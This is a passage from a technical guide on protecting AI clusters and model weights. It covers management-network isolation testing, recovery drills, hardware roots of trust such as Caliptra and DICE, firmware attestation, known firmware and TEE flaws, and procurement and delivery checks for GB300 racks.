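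Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for the Canadian regulator, found that Rogers' management network ran over the same core. When the core failed, engineers lost remote access to the routers they needed to repair. Rogers' operations centre had no backup connection from another provider. Employees also used Rogers phones, so they struggled to reach each other until the company sent out competitors' SIM cards, nearly five hours into the outage.

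Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause. Its staff could not read the failed routers' error logs at first, and they had made several changes that night, so they didn't know which one to reverse. Copies of the logs already stored elsewhere would probably have shortened the search.

The upgrade had seven phases, and the change that caused the outage was in the sixth. Rogers had rated the whole project as high risk, but its software lowered the rating after each success, so by then the change was rated low risk and didn't need a laboratory test. An operator that rolls out firmware in stages could easily make the same mistake. Success on the first rack justifies proceeding to the next, but a different file still needs a second approver.

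Rogers has since built a physically and logically separate management network and added connections from other providers. The CRTC considers the cause resolved, according to its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball*.

An AI company can copy both measures, but a backup connection gives attackers another way in, so it should end at the same firewall and bastion as the main one. A weight enclave that permits no outside connection must instead always have someone close enough to reach the racks quickly.

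### Testing whether the isolation still holds

Separation tends to decay through small exceptions that somebody made for a good reason and then forgot. Each of these tests finds a different kind:

| Test | What a failure looks like | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Connection attempts from production | A BMC responds to a login server, a user's job or an office laptop | A firewall exception left over from a repair, or a BMC that has switched to the host's network port |
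| Port scan inside the management network | An unlisted device, or IPMI switched on again | A technician's laptop, or a replacement board with factory settings |
| Cable and route audit | A production server's hardware address on the wrong management port, or management addresses in an office router | A temporary cable, or a route announced too widely |
| Inspection of the racks | A box with an antenna or a phone line | A vendor's support modem |
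| Password trial | One device's password works on another | A reused password |
| Recovery drill | Administrators can't log in, find an address or reach a colleague | A hidden dependency on production |

Software can make the connection attempts every night. Testing three services on 1,500 management ports from four places takes 18,000 attempts, or three minutes at 100 per second. The test should cover both IPv4 and IPv6, because the Infra Controller requires BMCs that support IPv6, and a firewall with rules only for IPv4 may let IPv6 traffic through.

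If every attempt fails, either the isolation works or the test is broken. To tell these apart, staff can set up a dummy device that production machines are supposed to reach. If the test can't reach it, the other failed attempts that night don't show that the isolation works. On rented servers, staff should also try to reach the BMC from inside the host with full administrator rights, because NVIDIA relies on the Infra Controller to block that path.

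Operators can use port scans to check what is on the network against what should be there. The Infra Controller's list of expected machines helps because it pairs each BMC's hardware address with the serial number of its chassis. Some BMCs crash when a scanner sends them unusual requests, so it is wise to scan a few first and the rest slowly.

A temporary cable is easiest to find in the switches' records of hardware addresses. If a management port meant for a power shelf shows the address of a server's production network card, somebody has plugged in the wrong cable or left a temporary one in place. A route audit checks the routers of the office and production networks for management addresses. The only ones there should be those needed for the path to the bastion.

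A modem with its own mobile connection appears in neither place if it is attached to a serial port, so someone has to walk along the racks and look for it. Staff can also ask each vendor in writing how the vendor would connect in an emergency, which may be quicker.

For the password trial, staff try one BMC's password on a sample of other BMCs, once per device to avoid locking accounts. They should also try their ordinary company passwords on the bastion. If any attempt succeeds, a stolen password would give access to more systems than the operator thought, and the operator should change every password in the affected group.

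Recovery drills can find problems that the other tests can't. Rogers held drills before its outage, but they did not reveal that the operations centre lacked a backup connection or that staff had no other phones. Facebook regularly shut down whole data centres for practice, but had never simulated the loss of its backbone. Xona Partners recommends drills that go beyond talking through a scenario.

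A useful drill for an AI cluster starts by cutting the management network off from production, the company directory and the office network. The on-call engineer then has to get in by the emergency route, read the console of a core switch and power-cycle a spare server, while someone times the exercise. Common obstacles would be a second factor that needs the office network, a password stored on a production server, or a door whose badge reader has stopped working.

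The drill should include switching the cluster back on. After the 2021 outage, Facebook restored its services gradually because a sudden jump of tens of megawatts in power use could have damaged its electrical systems. Sixteen GB300 racks draw up to 2.3 megawatts, so administrators should practise starting them a few at a time.

Staff can rehearse some of this on a simulator instead of the cluster. Version 2.1 of the Infra Controller includes one that imitates BMCs. NVIDIA has tested it with 4,500 simulated servers, and it must not run alongside real hardware. It is good for practising a mass restart or a failed update, but it won't reveal a misplaced cable, so at least one drill a year should use the real network.

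## How a hardware root of trust verifies firmware

Two-person approval and staged updates control which firmware file staff install. Secure boot and attestation then check what each component actually runs.

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, is a good example because anyone can read its design. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, and the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, hosts it. Commercial roots of trust differ in the details, but most verify firmware in a similar sequence.

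### From power-on to running firmware

When a chip with a root of trust gets power, this happens:

1. The chip runs code from read-only memory (ROM). The manufacturer builds this code into the silicon, so no update or intruder can change it.
2. The ROM code reads the first piece of firmware, its signature and the maker's public key. It hashes the key and compares the result with a hash in the chip's fuses, which the factory can write only once.
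3. If the key is right, the ROM code uses it to check the signature. If either check fails, the chip doesn't run the firmware.
4. The ROM code records a hash of the firmware, called a measurement, and starts the firmware.
5. The first piece of firmware checks, measures and starts the second piece, which does the same for the third, until the whole system is running.

Steps 2 and 3 are secure boot, and step 4 is measured boot. In step 4, each stage records the hash of the next stage's code before that code runs, so altered code can't keep its own hash out of the record.

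CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification adds a second signature, from the chip's owner. If the owner's key is also in the fuses, the chip rejects firmware that only the maker has signed. Someone who stole the maker's signing key would still need the owner's.

Caliptra's ROM can hold eight measurements before the rest of Caliptra's firmware is running. If the chip loads more pieces of firmware than that, the specification requires it to switch off attestation until the next full restart, because a report with a missing measurement could pass for a complete one.

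### Two boots with toy numbers

A chip doesn't need to keep every measurement in protected memory. It can combine them in one register, which other code can add to but not overwrite. Each new measurement changes the register like this:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is a hash function, and || means that the chip joins the two numbers end to end before hashing them. Real values have 256 or 384 bits. An example small enough to work by hand can replace H with a simple rule that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits.

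For example, a BMC might load a boot loader, an operating system kernel and its management software, whose measurements are 42, 17 and 63 respectively. If somebody alters the kernel before a second boot, its measurement might change to 85. This example assumes that the altered kernel passes the signature check, because otherwise the boot would stop there.

| Stage | Genuine boot | Altered boot |
|---|---|---|
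| Register at the start | 0 | 0 |
| After the boot loader | 7 × 0 + 42 = 42 | 7 × 0 + 42 = 42 |
| After the kernel | 7 × 42 + 17 = 311, keep 11 | 7 × 42 + 85 = 379, keep 79 |
| After the management software | 7 × 11 + 63 = 140, keep 40 | 7 × 79 + 63 = 616, keep 16 |

The values from the two boots differ from the kernel onward, even though the management software is the same in both. The final value depends on everything the BMC loaded.

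The altered kernel is already running when the BMC measures the management software, so it can submit a false measurement for that last stage. With the toy rule, it could submit 87 to bring the register to 40, because 7 × 79 + 87 = 640. With a 384-bit hash, finding a measurement that produces a chosen register value would take about 2^384 attempts.

The final value alone doesn't show which piece changed, so devices usually also send a log of the separate measurements. The verifier, the machine that checks the report, repeats the calculation from the log. An accurate log of 42, 85 and 63 gives 16, which matches the register, and the log shows that the kernel changed. A forged log that replaces 85 with 17 gives 40, which doesn't match.

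### From the report to a decision

The verifier now has to get the register's value from the BMC without trusting the BMC's software or anything on the network between them:

1. The verifier sends a random number, such as 5831.
2. The root of trust signs a report that contains 5831 and the register's value. The private key for this signature never leaves the chip.
3. The verifier checks the chain of certificates that links the device's key to the maker. It already has the maker's own certificate at the top of the chain.
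4. It checks the signature and looks for 5831 in the report. An intruder who replayed a report from before the alteration would send an old number.
5. It compares the register's value with the reference value, 40. The genuine boot passes and the altered one, with 16, fails.
6. It releases a key to a device that passed and refuses one that failed.

The key in the last step can be the one that decrypts a model's weights. A server that fails verification then has only the encrypted weights, so nobody has to notice the failure and react in time to protect them.

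NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes such a system for rented or shared hardware. The system relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), parts of a processor that encrypt a program's memory and prevent the host's operating system and administrators from accessing it. Running programs inside TEEs is called confidential computing.

In NVIDIA's design, software inside the TEE collects signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU and sends it to a key broker. The broker passes the evidence to a separate attestation service, which compares it with known-good measurements. If the evidence matches, the broker issues a token, which the software exchanges for the key that decrypts the model. The decrypted model is readable only inside the protected memory.

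For specialised hardware such as GPUs, the attestation service can delegate the check to an online service run by NVIDIA or Intel. A weight enclave without an outside connection has to run the whole check inside, and staff have to carry in new reference values and lists of revoked certificates along with the firmware.

### How DICE ties keys to code

In the boots above, the same key signs whatever value is in the register. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a scheme from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, makes the key itself depend on the code. Caliptra uses it like this:

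1. At the factory, the chip receives a random secret, which its fuses hold in encrypted form. Only the chip's own hardware can decrypt the secret. It does so at a full restart and clears the decrypted copy straight after use.
2. The ROM code derives a permanent identity key from the secret. The maker issues a certificate for this key during manufacture.
3. The ROM code derives a second identity key, which also depends on random numbers that the owner can add. The first key signs a certificate for the second.
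4. The ROM code mixes in the hash of the first firmware and the chip's security state, including whether debugging is unlocked. The result is a new secret and a new key pair, with a certificate that lists the hash.
5. The first firmware repeats this for the second piece. It hands over the new secret but keeps its own.

Leaving out the owner's numbers and the security state, each step has the form:

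next secret = HMAC(current secret, hash of next code)

HMAC hashes data together with a secret. If the toy rule stands in for HMAC and the starting secret is 58, the boot loader's measurement of 42 gives 7 × 58 + 42 = 448, and keeping the last two digits leaves 48. The genuine kernel, whose measurement is 17, then receives 53, from 7 × 48 + 17 = 353. The altered kernel, whose measurement is 85, receives 21, from 7 × 48 + 85 = 421.

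To get 53, the altered kernel would need the 48 that the boot loader withheld, and a real HMAC can't be run backwards to find it. The altered kernel can still sign reports with its own key, but the boot loader issued that key's certificate, which contains the altered kernel's hash.

An ordinary firmware update changes the keys too. The stage below issues the new certificate on the chip itself, so the chip doesn't need anything from the factory.

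Someone who copied the factory secret before delivery could calculate every key derived from it and impersonate the chip. To protect against this, the owner can write fresh random numbers into the chip's fuses when it arrives, register the resulting second identity key, and from then on accept only that identity.

This works only if the thief can't impersonate the chip during registration, so it is safer to register new hardware on a closed network in the receiving area than after installation. Caliptra has only two 16-byte slots for these numbers, and nobody can rewrite them, so a second-hand buyer may find both already used.

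### Carrying attestation between components

Many components in a server have no direct connection to a remote verifier, so they first authenticate themselves to another component using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a DMTF standard. The requester, often the BMC, sends a request, and the responder, such as a GPU, answers it.

The requester and responder negotiate an SPDM version and cryptographic algorithms. The requester fetches the responder's certificates, sends a random number and receives signed measurements. They can also set up an encrypted session. In a chip with Caliptra, another processor on the chip can handle the SPDM messages and request each signature from Caliptra, so that processor never holds the private key.

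The BMC can also pass a random number from the verifier to the GPU and return the GPU's signed answer. An intruder on the BMC could block the answer but couldn't change it without invalidating the signature.

Such an intruder might instead forward the verifier's question to a genuine GPU in a different server. The verifier therefore needs a list of which GPU identity belongs in which chassis, and should treat a valid answer from the wrong GPU as a failure.

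Support for SPDM differs between products. According to Converge Digest, NVIDIA's BlueField-4 network card attests itself over SPDM 1.1. CHIPS Alliance (2026) expects version 1.5 to add standard messages for installing an operator's own identity certificates. Until then, operators need vendor-defined messages to install them.

### Protect, detect, recover

Verifying firmware at startup is only part of what NIST asks for in SP 800-193, its guidelines on firmware resilience. They set out three duties:

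- **Protect** firmware against unauthorised changes. The component accepts only signed updates and blocks any other way of writing to its firmware memory.
- **Detect** changes that happen anyway, ideally before the altered code runs.
- **Recover** by restoring a good copy, automatically or when an administrator orders it.

In NVIDIA's 2023 study, an intruder who controlled a BMC could write to the host's boot firmware. Protection would have blocked such a write. If protection had failed, detection would have found the altered firmware at the next start, and recovery would have replaced it from a backup.

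The iLOBleed implant is a good argument for keeping recovery separate from the firmware it restores. The implant could fake upgrades because the firmware that administrators wanted to replace also carried out the upgrades.

CHIPS Alliance considers it trivial for someone with tools and access to the circuit board to defeat two of the three duties, updates and recovery, wherever on the board they run. The third, detection, is harder to defeat if it happens inside the processor. Caliptra's core therefore verifies its own code and reports measurements for the rest of the chip, while other parts handle updates and recovery.

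### A TPM, a guard chip or a built-in block

Three kinds of hardware can take on some of these duties. A TPM is usually a separate chip that stores measurements and signs reports. An external guard chip sits between a processor and the memory that holds its firmware. A block such as Caliptra is built into the processor, GPU or BMC chip.

| | TPM | External guard chip | Built-in block (Caliptra) |
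|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | No | Yes, it can block writes and hold the processor until the firmware passes | From version 2.0, if the chip maker uses the full subsystem |
| Detect | Records what other code reports to it | Checks the firmware memory before the processor starts | Checks its own code and records the rest |
| Recover | No | Yes, from a backup copy | From version 2.0, with the full subsystem |
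| Main weakness | Depends on the first code being honest | A device on the memory connection can deceive it | Has to be in the chip from the design stage |

A TPM cannot detect false measurements. In the toy example, a compromised boot loader could report the expected values, 42 for itself and 17 for an altered kernel, and the TPM would sign the result. Something outside the TPM therefore has to measure the first piece of code.

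A guard chip can verify firmware, and a server maker can add one to a board without waiting for a new processor. According to *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations*, many customers add such chips because protection in processor microcode covers only a limited area. But a person with physical access could install a device that supplies genuine firmware to the guard chip and different firmware to the processor. CHIPS Alliance considers a reasonably skilled attacker capable of this.

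A root of trust built into the chip checks its own code there, out of reach of a device attached outside the chip. In Caliptra's simpler mode, though, it is almost as dependent on other components as a TPM, because the chip's other ROM code, which can't be changed, has to submit the measurements. Caliptra's threat model also excludes attackers who open the chip's package, and CHIPS Alliance recommends but does not require countermeasures against some less invasive attacks, such as disturbing the power supply.

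A well-equipped server would have all three. The TPM covers the host's software, guard chips can restore the BMC and the boot firmware, and built-in blocks give each major chip its own identity. A buyer who can't yet get Caliptra still gains a lot from a guard chip on the BMC, since most intruders come in over a network.

### Caliptra's current version and where it ships

Caliptra 2.1 was the newest version listed in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* in May 2026. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the hardware design for version 2.1 on 15 October 2025. The August 2026 programme for an industry summit included talks on version 2.2, which adds a USB connection for loading firmware, but gave no release date.

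Version 1.0 covered identity, measurement and attestation. Version 2.0 added secure boot, recovery and signatures that should withstand quantum computers. Version 2.1 added quantum-resistant key exchange and a key-management system for self-encrypting drives.

The latest design is not what servers contain today, because chips take years to get from design to sale. When the partners finished version 1.0, Dark Reading (2024) reported that the first chips should reach the market in 2026. The evidence on actual products is thin:

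- ASPEED's AST2700, the successor to a widely used BMC chip, includes Caliptra, according to ServeTheHome.
- Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its server control chips, and planned to launch them in 2024.
- Microsoft (2025) lists Caliptra in the design of its Azure cloud servers.

A summary of the press report *Microsoft shows off custom silicon keeping Azure on lockdown* describes a module with Caliptra 2.0 as standard in the 2025 Azure fleet. The version number is hard to believe because the roadmap in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) schedules version 2.0 only for April 2025.

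NVIDIA is one of Caliptra's four founders, but that doesn't mean its current GPUs contain Caliptra. A buyer should ask which version of Caliptra each chip has and whether it verifies the chip's firmware or only records it.

### Genuine firmware with known flaws

Attestation doesn't catch flaws in the maker's own code. A BMC would pass even if it ran an OpenBMC release with the login bypass that Moore's team found.

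An operator has to remove reference values as well as add them. When a manufacturer fixes a serious flaw, the operator should remove the old release's hash from the list. Removing it on the day of the patch would make all 288 compute trays in a 1,152-GPU cluster fail verification at once, so it makes sense to set a deadline and remove the hash when the staged update is complete.

Caliptra's firmware also carries a security version number, which the project raises after serious fixes. The chip can use this number to reject older releases even if their signatures are valid.

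Makers sign and measure BMC firmware as one large image, so a small fix to one program changes the hash of the whole image. An operator that builds its own version of OpenBMC can't use anyone else's reference values and has to calculate its own. Engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense have proposed measuring each software package separately, which would also show an operator exactly what had changed.

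### Stolen and weak signing keys

Anyone who steals a manufacturer's signing key can sign firmware that secure boot will accept. In 2023, a ransomware group published files stolen from the computer maker MSI, including private keys for signing firmware.

Attestation can still catch firmware signed with a stolen key, since the firmware's hash isn't among the reference values. This doesn't work if the same key also signs the list of reference values, so a maker should sign the list with a separate key. It also doesn't work if the operator accepts any firmware with a valid signature without comparing its hash to the list.

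An attacker may not need the signing key if the signature check is weak. In February 2025, Google found that AMD's processors used an insecure hash when they checked signatures on microcode, the updates that change how a processor carries out instructions. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, an attacker could use this flaw to load malicious microcode on machines that used AMD's confidential-computing technology, SEV-SNP.

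### Supermicro's three rounds of fixes

Supermicro took more than a year to fix the check its BMCs run on new firmware. NVIDIA's security researchers found the original flaw, which Supermicro patched in January 2025.

To verify a signature, the BMC must identify which parts of the file the signature covers. Supermicro's BMCs took that information from the uploaded file, so a file could contain altered firmware and still pass. An attacker needed administrator access to the BMC first, but could then install code that stayed in place and controlled both the BMC and the server.

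Ivanov (2025) reported in *Broken Trust* that the security company Binarly had bypassed the patch and found a similar flaw in a second motherboard, the X13SEM-F. Supermicro fixed both. Binarly bypassed those fixes too, and a third round followed in January 2026.

The X13SEM-F is the more worrying of the two boards because Supermicro advertises a root of trust for its BMC. At startup, that feature checked only the boot loader, so the BMC ran a kernel that Binarly had altered. This is like ending the check at 42 in the toy boots, before the two diverged.

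Ivanov also found that the board accepted older genuine firmware and used test keys to check some parts of the image at startup. Supermicro replied that additional code checks the image with its production keys. This reply is less reassuring because the update check, which is part of that additional code, was flawed.

Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, concluded that the third round of patches fixes the update check. The corrected firmware is version 01.08.08 for the X12STW-F and 01.06.10 for the X13SEM-F. GCVE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026) lists no known exploitation of the X13SEM-F flaw as of January.

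Two weaknesses remained. Supermicro hadn't replaced its signing keys, and on the X13SEM-F it had put the new checks in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the more protected environment that ran the old ones. An intruder with full control of the BMC might therefore be able to bypass the new checks.

A buyer should ask which piece of code is the last one the chain covers, because a purchase contract that says only "has a hardware root of trust" doesn't specify this. The maker can demonstrate the coverage on a sample server by making a harmless change to that code and showing that the BMC refuses to start it or reports a different hash.

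### A flaw in Caliptra itself

Caliptra, which has an open design, had a similar problem. In August 2026, OSV's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass* (2026) disclosed a flaw in ROM versions 2.1.0 to 2.1.1. During an update, an attacker who already controlled another processor on the chip could change firmware after Caliptra had verified it and before it loaded.

After that, the attestation reports still contained the hash of the image that had passed verification, so an operator comparing them with reference values would have seen a match.

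The project has corrected the code, but a chip's ROM normally can't be replaced after manufacture. Few products are likely to contain the affected versions, because the project finished them only in early 2026. The case is still a reason to ask a chip maker exactly which ROM version it uses and how it plans to handle any flaw found in it.

### Attestation keys read from the memory bus

A verifier has to assume that only the chip can use its attestation key. In 2025, researchers showed that this assumption can fail for server processors from both Intel and AMD.

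The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks worked on older servers with DDR4 memory. A few weeks later, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University presented *TEE.fail*, which works on current DDR5 servers. The equipment, which costs under $1,000 according to The Hacker News (2025), fits between the processor and a memory module and records the traffic between them.

The traffic is encrypted, but the same data can produce the same encrypted pattern again, so someone who watches long enough can learn what some of the patterns stand for. The researchers recovered attestation keys this way, including from fully updated machines that the manufacturers' own checks rated as trustworthy.

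An attacker with a stolen key can sign a valid attestation report for an unprotected machine. The researchers showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing, because they could run AI workloads outside any TEE and still pass attestation.

Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel (2025) confirmed that the attack extends to its 4th and 5th generation Xeon and its Xeon 6 processors, and said that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason.

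The replies are consistent with what both companies had promised, but they matter a great deal for one popular use of confidential computing. NVIDIA presents the technology as a way for model developers to put secret weights on somebody else's hardware, but the hardware's owner can open the server. NVIDIA's list of what the design doesn't protect includes application flaws, interrupted service and network connections, but omits physical attacks.

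A company that trains models in its own building is better protected, because an attacker would have to get past guards and cameras and then open up a server to work on it. The company should also accept reports only from machines it has registered, so that a key stolen from a server elsewhere would be useless. A key stolen from its own racks would still work.

Confidential computing is still useful against an intruder who comes over the management network, because someone who takes over a host through its BMC has no device on the memory bus. If the weights are inside a working TEE, the intruder should find only encrypted memory.

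### Why Blackwell depends on the CPU

A GPU with its own root of trust may still rely on the CPU. In the SL5 Standard's *Security Architecture Overview*, Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE) for memory isolation and code verification.

This is how an attack on Intel's or AMD's memory could affect a GPU that nobody had touched. Attesting the GPU alone is therefore not enough to protect the weights. A verifier must receive valid reports from both the CPU and the GPU before it releases a key, and a flaw in either can expose the model.

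Blackwell therefore does not meet the SL5 Standard's rule on blocking the host. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the owner does not have to trust the CPU. The accelerator controls access to its own memory and attests the sequence of tasks it carries out.

The sequence of operations matters because an attacker could combine several approved ones to smuggle data out. Each would have a valid signature and a known hash, so ordinary attestation would not detect the attack. As an alternative, Thiergart and colleagues suggest running only large, pre-combined programs that someone has checked for such leaks. A company could do this without its chip supplier's help, but its engineers would have to recheck the programs whenever they changed the model's code.

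## Applying the requirement to every component

A GB300 NVL72 rack contains about 490 parts with their own firmware. NVIDIA's documents indicate that about 300 of them support attestation, so a rule against running any rack with a part that can't attest would exclude every GB300 NVL72. A usable requirement starts with a list of the parts and a decision about how to handle each one that can't attest.

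### The firmware in one GB300 rack

NVIDIA (2025) lists most of this firmware in the release notes for version 1.0.1 of the rack's system software. In a compute tray, one package contains the firmware for the GPUs, the host's boot firmware, the host management controller, an FPGA and a CPLD. An FPGA is a chip that takes its circuit layout from a file. A CPLD is a smaller chip of the same kind, typically used for tasks such as switching on power in the right order. Other packages cover the BMC and the ConnectX-8 network cards, which carry traffic to GPUs in other racks.

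These packages come with reference values in the CoRIM (concise reference integrity manifest) format. NVIDIA would have little reason to publish reference values for parts that can't attest, but a file for a whole package doesn't prove that every chip in it can attest.

For some parts the evidence is more direct. NVIDIA's attestation guide for the switch trays of the earlier GB200 rack lists five attesting roots of trust per tray: one each for the BMC, the FPGA and the boot firmware, and two for the NVLink switch chips. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* also covers ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3 cards. NVIDIA's documentation for the BlueField-3 BMC describes two roots of trust per card, one for the card itself and one for its BMC.

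For the power shelves, NVIDIA's notes for version 1.0.6 (2026) list firmware versions for power supplies and shelf controllers from Delta and LiteOn, but no reference values.

The table combines these documents with the part counts in NVIDIA's hardware description. It assumes one FPGA and one set of boot firmware per tray, and one controller per power shelf.

| Parts | Number per rack | Status |
|---|---|---|
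| GPUs | 72 | Attest |
| ConnectX-8 cards | 72 | Attest |
| BlueField-3 cards, and their BMCs | 18 of each | Attest |
| Compute trays: BMC, host management controller, boot firmware, FPGA | 18 of each | Probably attest |
| Switch trays: BMC, FPGA, boot firmware | 9 of each | Attest on GB200, probably here too |
| NVLink switch chips | 18 | Attest on GB200, probably here too |
| CPLDs in switch trays | 27 | Signed package only |
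| CPLDs in compute trays | 18 | Signed package, attestation unclear |
| Power supplies | 48 | Neither documented |
| Power shelf controllers | 8 | Neither documented |
| Drives | 90 | Not in the release notes |
| Management switches | 2 | Not in the release notes |
| Coolant distribution unit | 1 | Not in the release notes |

Drives have firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.05.1* lists versions for the drives and TPM in the DGX B300, a server related to the GB300. A buyer of GB300 racks has to ask the drive maker whether the drives attest.

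Even if a component can attest, the attestation may not cover all of its software. In the GB200 switch tray, the TPM records the boot loaders and some boot settings, but not the programs that the switch's operating system later runs.

The TPM's reports also aren't available through the switch's BMC, so the verifier has to fetch them through the tray's host management ports. An operator who left those ports unplugged would lose this check. On switch trays, it is better to keep these ports connected on a dedicated VLAN.

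### Four ways to handle a part that cannot attest

A sensible starting point for each component is what altered firmware in it could do. A drive may be able to read the host's memory because it sits on the server's internal PCIe bus. A power supply can't read anything, but it can cut the power.

Replacing the part is the cleanest solution. It suits drives, which several companies make, but not a CPLD that NVIDIA has soldered to its own board.

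For the CPLD, the operator can rely on attestation of the BMC. If the BMC's firmware is genuine, the operator can trust it to install only signed CPLD packages and to keep a record of them. This is weaker than attesting the CPLD itself, because it shows what the BMC installed, not what the CPLD contains now.

Restricting connections works well for power shelves. Their controllers can go on a separate VLAN where only the power-management server can reach them, and a firewall can block firmware updates outside maintenance hours. For drives, the equivalent is the IOMMU, a part of the processor that limits which memory each device can reach. Operators should check that it is on and not in passthrough mode, which leaves devices' memory access unrestricted.

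Any component that still cannot meet the requirement needs a written exception with an owner and an end date. For the power supplies, the exception might record that each rack has 48 units running Delta firmware 0104, with no attestation available. The worst case would be loss of the rack and possible damage. The units would be on a separate VLAN, two people would approve each update, and the exception would be reviewed in 12 months or at the next purchase.

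That exception would be easy to monitor. NVIDIA's *DGX GB300 Previous Releases* lists the same power-shelf versions for all six releases from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0, so any other version number is a reason to investigate. A matching number proves little, because the part reports its own version.

### Is "every component" achievable today?

A GB300 rack would fail the strict rule suggested earlier for a frontier training site on its power supplies alone, because that rule requires every component with replaceable firmware to attest before a server receives work.

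A workable rule is that every component that can read model weights, or control a component that can, must attest or sit behind hardware that limits what it can reach. This covers the GPUs, the network cards, the host's boot firmware and all the BMCs. All other parts need restricted connections and a written exception. Drives are the largest group still in doubt, so the first questions to suppliers should be about them.

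### Terms to put in the purchase contract

The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, has ready-made terms. Hummel (2026), in *Requirements*, sets out version 1.0 of its S.O.L.I.D. standard, which covers chips, firmware, whole servers and the vendor's own processes. A buyer can refer to it and add a few specifics:

| Term | What to ask for | How to check it |
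|---|---|---|
| Device identity | A factory certificate, and a way to install the operator's own | Fetch the certificate from a sample and match it to the maker's list |
| Reference values | A signed CoRIM file with every firmware release | Compare the file with a fresh report |
| Rollback protection | Refusal of any release older than the last serious security fix | Try to install one |
| Support period | Security fixes until a named date | Compare the date with the planned life of the rack |
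| Independent review | A published report on the version delivered | Match the version numbers |

The Open Compute Project's specification for identity certificates describes how a certificate stops working when the data behind a device's key changes. The contract should list the events that cause this, or staff will mistake some of them for a swapped part.

Support for CoRIM has improved quickly. In April 2025, ConnectX-7 was the only product with CoRIM files on NVIDIA's online service, according to the internet standards body IETF. By December, NVIDIA listed them for most GB300 packages. But the network-card files follow a draft of the specification, and NVIDIA may change them when the final version appears, so the operator's verification software has to be easy to update.

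The rollback term needs careful wording. S.O.L.I.D. forbids a device from running older firmware that has been written over a newer version. NVIDIA made such a downgrade in release 1.0.6, which returned the compute trays from boot firmware 02.05.13 to 02.05.06, apparently because processor cores were locking up. An absolute ban would have kept customers on the faulty version. With a security version number like Caliptra's, the maker can block a dangerous release and still reverse an unreliable one. The Open Compute Project's secure-boot design likewise requires a way to revoke firmware that the maker has already signed.

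S.O.L.I.D. requires vendors to report and fix vulnerabilities but does not specify for how many years. NVIDIA (2026) maintains its long-term firmware releases for ConnectX-8 for up to three years. A company that plans to use its racks for five years should ask, preferably before buying, what happens when that support ends.

Current hardware doesn't meet all of S.O.L.I.D. The standard specifies SPDM 1.5 and signatures that should withstand quantum computers, but the GB200 switch tray uses SPDM 1.1 and an older kind of signature. The product breakdown in Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* covers servers, accelerators, network equipment and disks, but not power shelves, so the contract should explicitly extend the firmware rules to power shelves.

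### What an OCP S.A.F.E. review is worth

S.O.L.I.D. requires vendors to have their design and source code reviewed under S.A.F.E., a scheme that OCP launched in 2023. According to *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), the reviewer works out which attacks matter, examines the product, reports the flaws to the vendor and tests the fixes.

A review can have one of three scopes, each including the one before. Scope 1 covers flaws that let an attacker take over a component. Scope 2 adds interactions between components, and scope 3 adds physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's power supply to make it skip a signature check.

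Reviews have no pass or fail result, and the vendor decides whether to publish the short report at the end. If there is no published report, the vendor may never have ordered a review, or may not have liked the result. But a vendor must publish the report to claim S.A.F.E. endorsement, so a buyer should insist on seeing the published report and check its scope and any open findings.

The firmware version matters just as much. Two NCC Group consultants spent 30 person-days reviewing Caliptra (NCC Group, 2023), and the project fixed every finding. That review could not have caught the flaw disclosed in August 2026, because the flaw was in ROM versions that the project wrote later.

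S.A.F.E. allows follow-up reviews of whatever has changed. But NVIDIA has issued six GB300 firmware releases since October 2025, and a buyer may not be able to get a published review of each one. A buyer could reasonably ask for a review of each major version and a list of later changes to the code that checks signatures.

### Delivery and the first attestation

The maker should send the buyer a list of serial numbers and device certificates through a different channel from the hardware. When the rack arrives, staff can work through these steps in the receiving area, on a closed network:

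1. Compare the labels and seals with the list. Open a sample of trays and compare the boards with the maker's photographs.
2. Change the BMC passwords and read the firmware inventory. NVIDIA warns that some entries are occasionally missing, in which case staff should simply read it again.
3. Attest every device that can, before installing anything. An update could overwrite the evidence of tampering in transit.
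4. Install the current firmware, power the tray off completely and on again, and attest a second time.
5. Record which identity belongs in which tray, and install the operator's own certificates where the device allows it.

In steps 3 and 4, the verifier must supply its own random number. On NVIDIA's switch trays, this number is optional. If nobody provides one, the BMC picks it, which would let an intruder on the BMC replay an old report.

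NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* has installers set the BMC credentials and compare software versions with a bill of materials. The comparison is a good way to find a forgotten update, but iLOBleed showed that a version number does not prove which software is running.

The bill of materials, NVIDIA's *DGX GBx00_Bx00_SPOD_NMC 2.3.1* (2026), also lists no separate versions for the FPGA or the host management controller, so staff have to look these up in the release notes.

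### Routine checks and updates

After installation, the verifier should check each tray whenever the tray starts and again before it joins a job that uses secret weights. A daily check of every component catches parts that somebody swapped or restarted without reporting it.

Restarting the BMCs once a month, one rack at a time, also helps, because a report covers only what a device loaded at startup. The host can keep running during a restart, though staff should confirm this on a spare tray first.

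When new firmware arrives, its reference values have to reach the verifier before the first tray installs it, or the updated trays would fail.

NVIDIA's release notes show two ways in which a staged update can go wrong:

- In version 1.0.6, trays with memory from Micron or Hynix would not start without an extra patch. The spare trays used for the first stage should therefore include one with each supplier's memory, as well as one of each model.
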